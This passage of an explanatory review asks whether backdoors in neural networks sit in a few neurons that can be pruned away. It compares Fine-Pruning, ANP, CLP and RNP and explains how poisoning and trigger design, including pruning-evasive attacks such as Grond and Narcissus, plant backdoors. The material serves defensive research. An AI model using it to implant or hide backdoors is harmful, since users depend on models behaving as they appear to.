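# Is a Neural Network Backdoor Confined to a Few Neurons That Can Be Pruned?

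## Backdoors, neurons and what "localized" can mean

A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden behavior that an attacker plants in a neural network. The network works normally until its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, and then it does what the attacker chose. Researchers have studied backdoors since 2017, at first mostly in image classifiers and later in language models too. Many proposed repair methods assume that the backdoor sits in a small number of neurons, which a defender can find and delete while keeping the rest of the network. Researchers disagree about whether this is true, partly because they use the word "localized" for several different properties.

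A backdoored classifier might sort photographs into ten categories, such as airplanes, dogs and trucks, and get nearly all of them right. But when a small white square appears in the bottom right corner, it labels the photograph "airplane", whatever the photograph shows. The square is the trigger and "airplane" is the target class. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a more dangerous version, a traffic sign detector that identifies a stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it as a speed-limit sign.

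Triggers need not be patches. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, lists patterns blended into the whole image, triggers that change with the input, physical objects such as sunglasses, and, for text, altered characters, words or sentences. The attacker's aim can also vary. In one *BadNets* attack, the trigger makes the network classify every handwritten digit as the next one up, so there is no single target class.

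### How a backdoor gets into a network

Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the network makes few errors on a set of labeled examples. An attacker who can add examples to that set can therefore influence what the network learns. Gu and colleagues picked a random fraction of the training images, pasted the trigger onto copies of them, labeled each copy with the class the attacker wants, added the copies to the training set, and trained as usual. The copies show dogs, trucks and ships, all labeled "airplane". Because they all contain the square, weights that respond to it reduce the error.

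Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, write the objective as a sum of two losses, where a loss is a measure of error:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell\big(f(x_i;\theta),\,y_i\big)+\ell\big(f(x_i+\delta;\theta),\,t\big)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the weights, x for an image, y for its true label, δ for the trigger and t for the target class. The left-hand loss trains the network to classify clean images correctly, and the right-hand loss trains it to output t whenever the trigger is present. Both losses depend only on the network's outputs, so the formula does not determine which neurons produce this behavior, or how many.

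In the "clean-label" variant, the attacker can alter training images but not their labels. According to Vassilev and colleagues, this variant usually requires more poisoned examples but is the more realistic threat.

Where a backdoor is located depends a good deal on who the attacker is. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a poisoning attacker as controlling only a small portion of the training data. Someone else trains the network, so the attacker chooses the trigger and the poisoned examples but must accept whatever internal arrangement training produces.

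A supply-chain attacker hands over a finished model. In the scenario of Gu and colleagues, a user without enough computing power sends a network design to an outside trainer and accepts the returned weights if they are accurate enough on a private set of test images. The trainer has full control over how the weights are produced and can poison the data, change the training settings, or set weights by hand. Such an attacker can also add terms to the training objective, including terms that concern the network's internals.

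Defenders also differ in what they can inspect. *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2022) points out that a victim who trains on suspicious data can inspect the whole training set and the training process. A victim who adopts a ready-made model has its weights and usually a small set of clean examples. Pruning is mainly used in this second case.

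### Two scores

Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free inputs that the network gets right. Attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered inputs on which the network does what the attacker chose. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018), which introduced the idea of pruning backdoors away, defines ASR for an attack with a target class as the fraction of triggered test images that the network assigns to that class. For an attack that only aims to cause wrong answers, the paper uses the relative loss of accuracy. A network that is right on 80% of clean images and 20% of triggered ones then has an ASR of 1 − 20/80, or 75%.

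An attacker wants both clean accuracy and ASR to be high. High clean accuracy lets the model pass the user's checks, which contain no triggers. A defender wants to lower ASR without lowering clean accuracy. Judging a repair requires both numbers, because a network that guesses at random among ten classes has an ASR of about 10% but is useless.

A low ASR also does not mean that the network classifies triggered images correctly. If the attack's target is "airplane" and a repaired network classifies a dog with a white square as a truck, the result counts as a success for the defense, but the answer is still wrong. The defender can measure clean accuracy with clean images but cannot measure ASR without the trigger.

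### What counts as a neuron, and what pruning does to it

A network consists of layers, and each layer turns a list of numbers into another list. In a fully connected layer, a neuron takes all the outputs of the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple function. With the common ReLU function, negative sums become zero and positive ones stay as they are. The result is the neuron's activation. For a whole layer:

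$$a_i=\phi(w_i\,a_{i-1}+b_i)$$

where a is the list of activations, w the weights, b the biases and φ the function. Liu and colleagues call a neuron active on an input if its activation is above zero and dormant if it equals zero.

Convolutional layers, the standard building block of image classifiers, use small grids of weights called filters. A filter slides across the image and produces one number at each position, so its output is a map, or channel, showing where in the image some feature occurs. Papers define "neuron" differently. Gu and colleagues count every position in the map as a neuron and note that all neurons in a channel share one filter. In the pruning literature, a neuron is normally the whole channel, and when Liu and colleagues prune a neuron, the layer loses one output channel. Treating the whole channel as the neuron is more useful for repair, because a filter's weights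 act at every position at once. In the digit classifier of *BadNets*, the first layer has 16 channels, each a map of 24 by 24 positions, so deleting one neuron in this sense deletes 576 numbers.

Each layer of a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which in its basic form is a pair of fully connected layers with a wide row of hidden units between them. These hidden units are what people usually mean by a transformer's neurons. Both parts add their results to the residual stream, a running sum of activations from which later layers take their input. Partly because neither the attention part nor the residual stream consists of neurons in this sense, some researchers look for a direction in activation space, a vector with weight on many neurons at once, while others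 look for a set of neurons.

Pruning a neuron means setting its weights or its output to zero. Zheng and colleagues multiply a layer's weights by a mask, a grid of ones and zeros with zeros at the channels to be removed. A neuron whose incoming weights are zero may still output a constant because of its bias, but it no longer responds to the trigger or to any other input. Pruning therefore cannot remove one function of a neuron and leave another. Ablation is a closely related operation with a different purpose. An experimenter removes or replaces an activation, often for just one run, to see whether some behavior depends on it.

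### Trigger-activated change

To say which neurons belong to a backdoor, researchers need a way to measure how strongly each of them responds to the trigger. The usual measure comes from Zheng and colleagues, who call it trigger-activated change, or TAC. For channel k in layer l, and a set D of test images, they define it as

$$\mathrm{TAC}^{(l)}_k(D)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\big\|F^{(l)}_k(x)-F^{(l)}_k(\delta(x))\big\|_2$$

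F is the function from the input image to the channel's output, and δ(x) is now the image x with the trigger in it. A channel's TAC is the length of the difference between its output maps for the clean and triggered versions of an image, averaged over all test images. The length is the square root of the sum of the squared differences across positions. For example, if a channel with four positions outputs 1, 0, 2, 0 on the clean image and 1, 3, 2, 4 on the triggered one, the differences are 0, 3, 0 and 4, and the length is 5.

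The name also covers some variants. Iwahana and colleagues leave out the length and average the signed differences, so a rise on one image and a fall on another cancel. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) applies the idea to language models and averages the change in a layer's whole activation vector, which gives a direction rather than a score for each neuron. The original measure applies to convolutional networks. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) do not compute it for their vision transformer, arguing that its design assumes channels.

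TAC is a research tool, not a defense, because computing δ(x) requires knowing the trigger. Zheng and colleagues say so when they introduce TAC, and Iwahana and colleagues call it an "oracle metric". Researchers know the trigger because they planted the backdoor themselves, so they can use TAC to check whether a defense that works without the trigger has picked the right neurons.

Even as an oracle, TAC has limits. It measures how much a neuron responds, and Tajalli and colleagues stress that a strong response need not have much effect on the network's final answer. They add that the choice of layer matters, since the important channels may be in a different layer from the one under study. A conspicuous patch also changes activations in a network without a backdoor. They therefore divide a channel's TAC by the value for the same channel position in a benign network trained on the same data,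 and multiply the ratio by an estimate of the channel's influence on later layers.

### A layer of 100 neurons

The difference between response and influence is easiest to see in the last layer before the output. The network computes each class's score as a weighted sum of that layer's activations plus a constant, and predicts the class with the highest score. Suppose a neuron's activation rises by 10 when the trigger appears. If its weight toward "airplane" exceeds its weight toward "dog" by 0.5, the rise increases the "airplane" score by 5 relative to the "dog" score. If the two weights are equal, the same rise doesn't change the difference between the scores, although the neuron's TAC is just as high.

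Imagine such a layer with 100 neurons, in a network shown a photograph of a dog. The trigger adds 10 points to the score for "airplane", and the answer changes from "dog" to "airplane" if the trigger adds more than 6. Suppose two neurons contribute 5 points each and the other 98 contribute none. Pruning either of the two removes only 1% of the layer's neurons and leaves 5 points, so the network answers "dog" again.

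Suppose instead that every neuron carries 0.1 points. Pruning one leaves 9.9 points and pruning ten leaves 9, so the answer is still "airplane". The trigger fails only once forty neurons are gone and its contribution is down to 6. Pruning those forty also removes 40% of any clean evidence (the activity the network uses to tell dogs from trucks) that is spread evenly over the layer.

Forty is the favorable case for the defender because it assumes that the 6-point threshold stays fixed as neurons are removed, for instance because the lead of "dog" comes from the constants in the scores. If the lead instead comes evenly from the same 100 neurons, at 0.06 points each, pruning forty of them cuts it to 3.6 points, while the trigger still adds 6. The lead and the trigger's effect then shrink at the same rate, so the trigger's effect exceeds the lead however many neurons the defender removes.

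### Five questions in one word

The claim that a backdoor is localized can mean any of five things, and showing that one is true does not show whether the others are.

A backdoor is concentrated if a few neurons carry most of its effect. Concentration is a matter of degree, so a claim about "few" neurons should specify how many and in which layer. Concentration helps the defender but isn't essential. If the forty neurons in the example did nothing on clean images, pruning all of them would reduce clean accuracy no more than pruning one.

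Those neurons are necessary if removing them stops the attack. This depends on how far the trigger's effect exceeds the threshold, as well as on how concentrated the effect is. If two neurons carry 10 points each, the effect is as concentrated as before, yet removing one of them leaves 10 points, well over the threshold of 6. A defender who tests neurons one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Conversely, if the trigger adds only 6.05 points, spread evenly over the layer, pruning any single neuron brings the total just below 6 and stops the attack on this photograph, although no neuron carries more than about 1% of the effect.

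Another consideration is selectivity, meaning whether the network stays accurate on clean inputs after the neurons are removed. Suppose one of the two 5-point neurons also supplies most of the evidence for trucks. Deleting it would disable the backdoor but also ruin the network's ability to recognize trucks. A backdoor whose neurons also help process clean inputs is called entangled with normal function. Average accuracy can make such damage look small, since a network that can no longer recognize one of ten equally common classes may still classify nearly 90% of images correctly.

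Findability depends on what the defender knows. Measuring each neuron's response to the trigger is routine, but a defender who doesn't have the trigger must guess which neurons are suspicious from the weights or from behavior on clean images. Even a backdoor confined to one neuron could be missed if nothing distinguishes that neuron from the others. It is also hard to know when to stop pruning, because a defender who cannot measure ASR sees clean accuracy fall with each further cut but can't tell when the attack stops working.

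The last property is permanence, meaning whether the behavior stays gone. ASR after pruning measures only how often the tester's trigger works on the network at the time of the test. Owners often train a repaired network further to recover lost accuracy or adapt it to a new task, which changes the weights again. If only the pruned neurons could recognize the trigger, later training has little left to restore. If they were one step in a process whose other steps remain intact, a small change in the weights may be enough to make the attack work again.

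## The case that a few neurons carry the backdoor

Researchers who think backdoors are localized argue that the neurons that produce the attacker's answer are largely different from those that classify clean images. In *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023) describe a backdoored network as a mixture of clean neurons and backdoor neurons, where only the trigger activates the backdoor neurons. On this view, a defender who could accurately identify the backdoor neurons could prune them and keep a clean model. Most of the experiments behind this view date from 2018 to 2023. A larger comparison in 2025 tested four of the resulting defenses against the same set of attacks.

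### Neurons that stay idle on clean inputs

Early evidence comes from *Fine-Pruning*. Liu and colleagues reasoned that a network able to learn a backdoor without losing accuracy must have spare capacity. They recorded average activations in the last convolutional layer of a backdoored face recognition network and found neurons that were dormant on clean faces but active on faces with the trigger. Gu and colleagues had already seen this pattern in their own backdoored networks.

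The defense follows from this observation. The defender measures each neuron's average activation on clean images, then prunes neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, until clean accuracy has dropped by more than a set amount. Liu and colleagues tried this on three networks. One identified anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as a person the attacker had chosen. Another recognized spoken digits, and a noise pattern made it output the next digit up. The third was a traffic sign detector with the Post-it trigger from *BadNets*. In each network they pruned only the last convolutional layer.

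Pruning until clean accuracy had dropped by about 4% cut the attack success rate from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for spoken digits and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. These figures don't include the retraining that the full method adds.

So these networks did contain neurons that the backdoor needed and the clean task could mostly do without. But the experiment doesn't show that there were few of them. The attack success rate dropped sharply only once 68% to 82% of the layer had been pruned. In a 256-neuron layer, like the one in the speech network, that is 174 to 210 neurons.

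Many of the neurons in that 68% to 82% probably had nothing to do with the backdoor. Liu and colleagues describe three phases of pruning. The first neurons removed respond to neither clean nor triggered inputs, so accuracy and ASR stay the same. The next respond to the trigger but not to clean inputs, so ASR falls. The last respond to clean inputs, so accuracy falls. Only the second phase reflects the size of the backdoor, but the 68% to 82% also includes the idle neurons removed in the first. Average activity on clean images cannot distinguish a neuron that responds only to the trigger from one that never responds.

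### Adversarial Neuron Pruning

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, look for sensitive neurons instead of dormant ones. If a neuron pushes the network strongly toward the target class, then boosting that neuron artificially should produce the attacker's answer on an ordinary image, with no trigger present. Their method, usually called ANP, tests for this by changing the neuron's weights and bias by small percentages. The output of neuron k in layer l becomes

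$$h_k^{(l)}=\phi\Big((1+\delta_k^{(l)})\,w_k^{(l)\top}h^{(l-1)}+(1+\xi_k^{(l)})\,b_k^{(l)}\Big)$$

where h with the index l−1 stands for the outputs of the previous layer, and δ and ξ are the relative changes to the weights and the bias. Both must stay between −ε and ε. With ε at 0.4, the value used in the main experiments, the weights and the bias can each shrink to 60% or grow to 140% of their original size.

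Shrinking a dormant neuron's weights and increasing its bias is often enough to activate it. Suppose the weighted sum on a clean image is −1 and the bias is 0.8. The total is −0.2, so a ReLU neuron outputs zero. If the weights shrink to 60% of their original values and the bias grows to 140%, the total becomes −0.6 + 1.12 = 0.52, and the neuron is active.

The next step is to choose the changes for all n neurons together so that they do as much damage as possible on a small set of clean images:

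$$\max_{\delta,\,\xi\,\in[-\epsilon,\epsilon]^n}\;\mathcal{L}\big((1+\delta)\odot w,\;(1+\xi)\odot b\big)$$

L is the average loss on the clean images, and ⊙ multiplies each neuron's parameters by that neuron's own number. To find the maximum, Wu and Wang calculate how the loss changes with each δ and ξ, move every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, cut back any value that exceeds the limit, and repeat.

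They did this to three copies of ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. One was benign, one had a BadNets backdoor with a fixed patch, and one had a backdoor whose trigger changes from image to image. For the same ε, the backdoored networks made more errors than the benign one. The benign network's errors tended toward an unrelated class, but most of the backdoored networks' errors were images misclassified as "airplane", the attacker's target, although none of the images contained a trigger.

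A more mundane explanation is that a damaged network might fall back on the most common label. The BadNets attack relabels images from other classes as airplanes, which leaves 7,250 training images in that class and 4,750 in each of the others. To check this explanation, Wu and Wang trained a benign network on correctly labeled images with the same imbalance. Its error rate was close to that of the ordinary benign network, and it chose "airplane" much less often than the backdoored network did. A network with a different backdoor, trained on classes of equal size, also tended to choose the target class.

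To turn this finding into a defense, ANP gives each neuron a mask value m between 0 and 1, which multiplies its weights, and solves

$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^n}\Big[\alpha\,\mathcal{L}(m\odot w,\,b)+(1-\alpha)\max_{\delta,\,\xi\,\in[-\epsilon,\epsilon]^n}\mathcal{L}\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\,(1+\xi)\odot b\big)\Big]$$

The left-hand loss is the masked network's error on clean images, and minimizing it keeps useful neurons in place. The right-hand loss is the network's error after the most damaging perturbation, and shrinking the mask of a dangerous neuron reduces it. With α at 0.2, the error under perturbation counts four times as much as the error on clean images.

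In each round, the defender takes a batch of clean images and a set of random perturbations, moves the perturbations one large step in the damaging direction, and then adjusts the masks to reduce the combined loss. After 2,000 rounds, the defender prunes every neuron whose mask is below 0.2 and restores the others to full strength. Pruning removes a neuron's weights but keeps its bias. ResNet-18 uses batch normalization, which rescales each channel's output and could cancel the perturbations, so for that network the method perturbs and masks the rescaling parameters instead.

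Wu and Wang tested Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) on six attacks, using 500 clean images, or 1% of the training set. Pruning without any retraining reduced the attack success rate from between 93% and 100% to below 1% for five attacks and to 4% for the sixth, a clean-label attack. Clean accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points on average and 3.5 points at worst.

ResNet-18 has 4,810 neurons by the ANP paper's count. Against Blend, an attack that mixes a faint pattern into the whole image, ANP pruned 233 of them, or 4.8%. Against BadNets, ASR was low once ANP had pruned somewhat more than 5%. Removing about one neuron in twenty was enough, which is much stronger evidence that only a few neurons carry the backdoor than *Fine-Pruning* provides.

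The share of neurons pruned was very different in other networks. In a small convolutional network for handwritten digits, ANP cut ASR from nearly 100% to 0.4% by pruning 2 of the 48 convolutional neurons, and clean accuracy stayed at 99%. When Wu and Wang restricted pruning to the fully connected layer of the same network, ANP removed 150 of 512 neurons, and clean accuracy dropped to 92%. In a network with only fully connected layers, it removed 560 of 2,000 neurons, or 28%, and accuracy fell from 98% to 94%. Wu and Wang suggest that the neurons most closely tied to a simple trigger are in the early, convolutional layers.

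The number of pruned neurons also depends on the search. When Wu and Wang tested ANP against Blend with ten perturbation steps per round instead of one, at the same ε, it pruned 296 neurons but still left an ASR of 31%. They argue that a large perturbation makes many neurons sensitive, including ones unrelated to the backdoor, so a stronger search finds too many sensitive neurons to distinguish those that carry the backdoor.

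### Other signs of a backdoor neuron

A trigger is often a small change to the image that causes a large change in the output, so the neurons that detect it should be unusually sensitive to their input. Zheng and colleagues express this through the Lipschitz constant, the largest possible ratio between a change in a function's output and the change in its input that caused it. For a single channel the constant is hard to compute, but the weights give an upper bound:

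$$\|F_k^{(l)}\|_{\mathrm{Lip}}\;\le\;\|w_k^{(l)}\|_{\mathrm{Lip}}\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}\sigma(W^{(i)})$$

The symbol σ(W) is the largest factor by which a layer's weights can stretch any input. The product of these factors over earlier layers is the same for every channel in a layer, so comparing channels requires only each channel's own value, σ(W_k). Channel Lipschitzness pruning (CLP) removes a channel if this value exceeds μ + u·s, where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the values in that layer and u is a constant, set to 3 for CIFAR-10.

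CLP needs no images and took about three seconds on an ordinary processor. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, it lowered the average ASR from 98.7% to 2.8% and clean accuracy by 0.7 points. The rule also limits how much CLP can prune, because at most a tenth of any set of numbers can lie three or more standard deviations above the mean. CLP therefore disabled these backdoors by removing no more than 10% of the channels in any layer. The direct evidence that a high bound marks a backdoor channel is more limited. Zheng and colleagues plot the bound against TAC and find a strong correlation, but only for BadNets.

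Another sign concerns a neuron's pre-activation, the weighted sum plus bias before the function φ. Suppose a defender runs the network on a mixture of inputs, of which a share ρ contain the trigger. The distribution of a neuron's pre-activation z is then

$$p(z)=(1-\rho)\,p_{\text{clean}}(z)+\rho\,p_{\text{trigger}}(z)$$

If a neuron ignores the trigger, its clean and poisoned distributions coincide in a single peak. If the trigger shifts the sum far enough, a second peak appears. For two bell curves of equal size and spread, this happens when their means are more than two standard deviations apart. *UNIT* (2024) reports a similar shift in the closely related activations. Using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it compares 1,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned samples at neurons already selected as backdoor neurons. The two groups were indistinguishable in a clean model, but the poisoned samples produced much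 higher values in backdoored models. Because the neurons were preselected, this result shows how backdoor neurons behave but not how many there are. The second peak is most useful to a victim who still has the suspect training data, since it doesn't appear with clean images alone.

Li and colleagues expose backdoor neurons by damaging the network and then repairing it. Their method, RNP, first raises the loss on 500 clean images until the network does no better than guessing. Because these images contain no trigger, the damage falls mainly on clean function, and the damaged network tends to give the attacker's target label for everything. RNP then keeps the damaged weights θ̂ fixed and fits one mask value per filter to restore accuracy on the same images:

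$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^n}\;\mathcal{L}\big(f(x;\,m\odot\hat{\theta}),\,y\big)$$

The defender has to repair the network more coarsely than they damaged it, because adjusting every weight would reverse the damage without revealing which neurons carry the backdoor. According to Li and colleagues, repairing the network filter by filter forces it to reuse backdoor neurons for clean features, and the mask values of the filters containing those neurons fall toward zero. The defender then prunes the same filters from the original, undamaged network.

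RNP cut the average ASR from 96% to 5% across twelve attacks, again on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18. The paper also reports how many neurons were pruned, which makes it the most direct evidence among the older studies that few neurons carry the backdoor. The count ranged from 28 of 4,810 neurons (0.6%) for Blend to 155 (3.2%) for an attack optimized to give poisoned and clean images similar internal representations.

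The same experiments also show that such counts are a loose measure of a backdoor. ANP pruned only 42 neurons against Blend here, compared with 233 in the original study, and the ASR afterwards was about 0.5% in both cases. Each count is the number of removals that were enough for one method with one group of settings. The remaining neurons may still carry part of the backdoor's effect, but too little to reach the threshold.

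Shapley values, which come from game theory, can reveal what tests of single neurons miss: a pair of neurons that are each strong enough to carry the attack alone. Let N be the set of all n neurons and v(S) the ASR when only the neurons in S are working. The Shapley value of neuron k is its average contribution over all orders in which one could switch the neurons on:

$$s_k=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{k\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{k\})-v(S)\big]$$

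In such a pair, each neuron is the first to make the attack work in half of the orders, so each scores one half and every other neuron scores zero. Calculating the values exactly for 4,810 neurons would require measuring ASR for 2^4810 subsets, so a practical method has to estimate the values from a sample. Li and colleagues list a 2022 method by Guan and colleagues, which uses such estimates, among the existing ways to remove backdoors. A defender also needs the trigger, or a substitute for it, to measure ASR.

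### Twelve attacks, measured again in 2025

Each of these defenses was first tested on attacks and settings chosen by its own developers. In 2025, Xu and colleagues tested Fine-Pruning, ANP, CLP and RNP against the same twelve existing attacks, using ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10. By default, they poisoned 5% of the training data, and they ran the defenses with default settings. The table compares the average ASR after pruning in the original papers with the average over these twelve attacks.

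| Defense | Which neurons it prunes | ASR left, original paper | ASR left, 2025 test | Attacks left at 60% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning (2018) | Least active on clean images | 16% (3 attacks) | 56% | 7 of 12 |
| ANP (2021) | Sensitive to changed weights | 1% (6 attacks) | 16% | 1 of 12 |
| CLP (2022) | High Lipschitz bound | 3% (7 attacks) | 23% | 2 of 12 |
| RNP (2023) | Low mask after unlearning and recovery | 5% (12 attacks) | 23% | 1 of 12 |

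All four methods did worse than in their original papers. This is partly because the newer test includes attacks designed to be stealthier, but results also changed for the same attack. CLP left BadNets with an attack success rate of 1% in 2022 and 49% in 2025, and RNP left Blend with 0.3% in 2023 and 58% in 2025. The outcome depends on training details and settings that vary between studies.

Xu and colleagues count an attack as having resisted a defense if its ASR stays above 60%. Averaged over the four defenses, ASR was below 60% for ten of the twelve attacks, all except Narcissus (85%) and Adap-Blend (66%). That threshold is lenient, and only five attacks averaged below 10%. However, the average includes Fine-Pruning, which often fails. With the most effective of the four defenses for each attack, ASR fell below 10% for every attack except Narcissus, which stayed at 49%. The defense that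 worked against Adap-Blend also reduced clean accuracy from 93% to 79%.

Against Blend, Fine-Pruning left ASR at almost 100%, while ANP reduced it to 0.3%. Against another attack, DFST, Fine-Pruning left ASR at 94%, while ANP reduced it to 4%. ANP's success shows that removable neurons existed and Fine-Pruning missed them, so Fine-Pruning's failure did not mean that these backdoors were too spread out to prune. Fine-Pruning cuts only the last convolutional layer and selects neurons with low activity on clean images, so it misses backdoor neurons that are in earlier layers or are also active on clean images.

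Xu and colleagues then computed TAC for 512 neurons in each network. The values were far higher in backdoored networks than in benign ones, and some neurons stood out clearly from the rest. For ten of the attacks, they also pruned every neuron whose TAC exceeded a threshold, trying a range of thresholds. In all ten cases, some threshold gave low ASR and high clean accuracy.

This is the best evidence for the few-neurons view because TAC uses the real trigger, so the result does not depend on a defender's ability to guess. In these ten attacks, the neurons that responded most to the trigger were the ones the attack needed, and the network still worked without them. The test used a TAC threshold rather than a fixed number of neurons, so the evidence that these neurons are few comes from the plots. The plots agree with another measurement, which found that most of the change in the BadNets network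 was in a few neurons after FT-SAM, a defense that retrains the network and limits unusually large weights.

The paper also introduces an attack, Grond, designed to avoid prominent neurons, so its authors had some incentive to show that older attacks have them. A larger concern is that most of this evidence comes from one small network and one set of small images. Xu and colleagues also tested CLP on 200 classes from ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, using a newer convolutional design called InceptionNeXt. Six of eight attacks still had an ASR of 60% or more. The number of classes alone is unlikely to explain this failure, because Zheng and colleagues had reduced the average ASR to 2% on ResNet-18 in their 2022 tests on Tiny ImageNet, which also has 200 classes. The backdoor may be less concentrated in the newer network, or the Lipschitz bound may no longer identify the right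 channels.

### Why ordinary training might concentrate a backdoor

When a backdoor is planted by poisoning alone, training might concentrate it in a few neurons for several reasons. One is that the network has spare capacity, as Liu and colleagues describe, so it can use an idle neuron for the trigger without losing accuracy on clean images. Another is that the trigger is very easy to learn, since it appears in every poisoned example with the same label. Xu and colleagues note that networks learn a backdoor much faster than the main task.

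The arithmetic of training also favors neurons that already respond to the trigger. Consider the last layer again, where the score for "airplane" is a weighted sum of activations. With the usual loss for classifiers, one training step on a triggered image changes neuron k's weight toward "airplane" by

$$\Delta w_k=\eta\,(1-p_t)\,a_k$$

where η is the step size, p_t the probability the network currently assigns to "airplane", and a_k the neuron's activation. The neuron's contribution to the score is its weight times its activation, so this contribution grows in proportion to the square of a_k. Suppose two neurons have an activation of 10 on the triggered image and 98 others have an activation of 1. The contributions of the two grow by 100 units each and those of the others by 1 unit each. Two neurons out of a hundred therefore account for 200 of 298 units, or 67% of the increase.

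Training on clean images also affects which neurons carry the backdoor. A step on a clean photograph of a dog changes the same weight by −η·p_t·a_k, which weakens the link between "airplane" and any neuron that is active on dogs. If a neuron is silent on clean images, these steps leave its weight unchanged. Over many steps, the neurons that respond to the trigger and little else keep their strengthened links to "airplane". This calculation covers only one layer and assumes that the neurons respond unequally to begin with. If all hundred responded equally to the trigger, the same rule would spread the backdoor evenly.

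A backdoor may be even more concentrated when its trigger barely changes the image. Several newer attacks warp the image slightly or reduce its color depth, so that a person notices nothing. Xu and colleagues suspect that the network must amplify such a faint signal more to override the true class, which requires more influential internal features. Their results fit this idea. Pruning left three attacks of this general kind, WaNet, IAD and Bpp, with average attack success rates of 1% to 7%, compared with 34% and 40% for the plainly visible BadNets and Blend.

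None of these reasons requires backdoor neurons to be separate from clean ones. Li and colleagues divide the network's parameters into a clean set and a backdoor set, which they say may overlap. They also report that RNP becomes inaccurate when attackers poison 1% or less of the training data, and think that backdoor features are then easier to hide among clean ones. Zheng and colleagues found that varying the poisoned share between 1% and 10% made little difference to CLP.

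## The case that backdoor and normal function share neurons

Some researchers think that clean and backdoor neurons often overlap heavily, even when the attacker has only poisoned some training data and has not tried to influence the network's internals. If the neurons that carry the backdoor also classify clean images, then even if there are few of them, pruning them lowers clean accuracy and keeping them leaves the backdoor in place.

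### An intrusion detector that pruning could not repair

Early evidence comes from *Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems* (2019), in which Bachl, Hartl and colleagues trained neural networks to tell attack traffic from normal network traffic. Each input was a short list of statistics about one connection, or flow, such as its duration, number of packets and average packet length. They used two public datasets, each with more than two million flows, and a network of five fully connected layers with 512 neurons each.

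The trigger used the time-to-live value (TTL), a number in each internet packet that stops the packet from circulating forever. TTL is nearly always constant within a flow. The attacker changes the first packet's TTL by one, so the flow's TTL has a tiny standard deviation instead of zero. The backdoored networks classified attack flows with this trigger as harmless at least 99.8% of the time.

Bachl and colleagues then applied the rule from *Fine-Pruning*, removing the neurons with the lowest average activation on clean data first. This did not remove the backdoor, whether they pruned all layers, only the last or only the first, and accuracy on normal data fell once they pruned too many neurons. They also ranked neurons by how often they were active, tested whether dropout (a training technique that randomly switches neurons off) was causing the failure, and reversed the backdoor so that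 harmless traffic looked like an attack. Pruning still failed to remove the backdoor in all of these tests.

To find out why, they computed the correlation between each neuron's activation and the presence of the trigger. They argued that if backdoor and regular neurons were separate, every correlation would be either 1 or 0. Many values were in between, so they concluded that most neurons serve both functions.

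The correlations don't fully support that conclusion. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 on half of the triggered flows and 0 on all other flows. In a sample where half of the flows contain the trigger, its correlation with the trigger is only about 0.58, even though it is never active on clean flows. The failed pruning isn't conclusive either, because every variant chose neurons by low activity, and this rule later missed removable neurons in image classifiers.

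Bachl and colleagues found that their detectors used the average TTL to classify ordinary traffic, because TTL values happened to differ between attack and normal flows in both datasets. Changing one packet's TTL to trigger the backdoor also shifts that average slightly, so a neuron that responds to TTL could be useful for both the backdoor and normal classification.

A second model in the same paper shows how overlap can start in the data. Bachl and colleagues planted the same backdoor in random forests, which combine many decision trees, and pruned the leaves (the endpoints of a tree's decisions) that clean data rarely reached. In one dataset, only 7 regular flows had a varying TTL, and pruning cut the backdoor's success rate to nearly zero while accuracy stayed above 99%. In the other, 965 regular flows had a varying TTL, and the backdoor still worked about 30% of the time after pruning.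 Bachl and colleagues attribute the difference to these regular flows, which resemble triggered ones.

These results may not generalize far beyond small networks trained on tables of numbers. In a fully connected layer, each input statistic reaches every neuron, so a trigger in one statistic can affect all 512 neurons. Wu and Wang likewise had to prune a much larger share of a fully connected digit classifier than of ResNet-18. Even the intrusion detector's backdoor was spread unevenly over the layers. Pruning part of the first layer and then briefly retraining weakened it noticeably, mainly on one dataset. Bachl and colleagues think the first layer mattered because the trigger was so simple.

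### Triggers made from the target class's own features

For image classifiers, the most convincing mechanism involves triggers that resemble the target class. A white square has nothing to do with airplanes, so the network has to learn a new connection between them. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *Narcissus*, compute a trigger for which the connection largely exists already:

$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\sum_{(x,t)\in D_t}\ell\big(f_{\text{sur}}(x+\delta),\,t\big)$$

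D_t is a set of images from the target class t, and f_sur is a surrogate model that the attacker trains as a stand-in for the victim's. The set Δ contains the triggers that change no pixel value by more than 16 out of 255. If the target class is "bird", the formula selects the faint pattern that, when added to photographs of birds, most increases the surrogate's confidence that they show birds.

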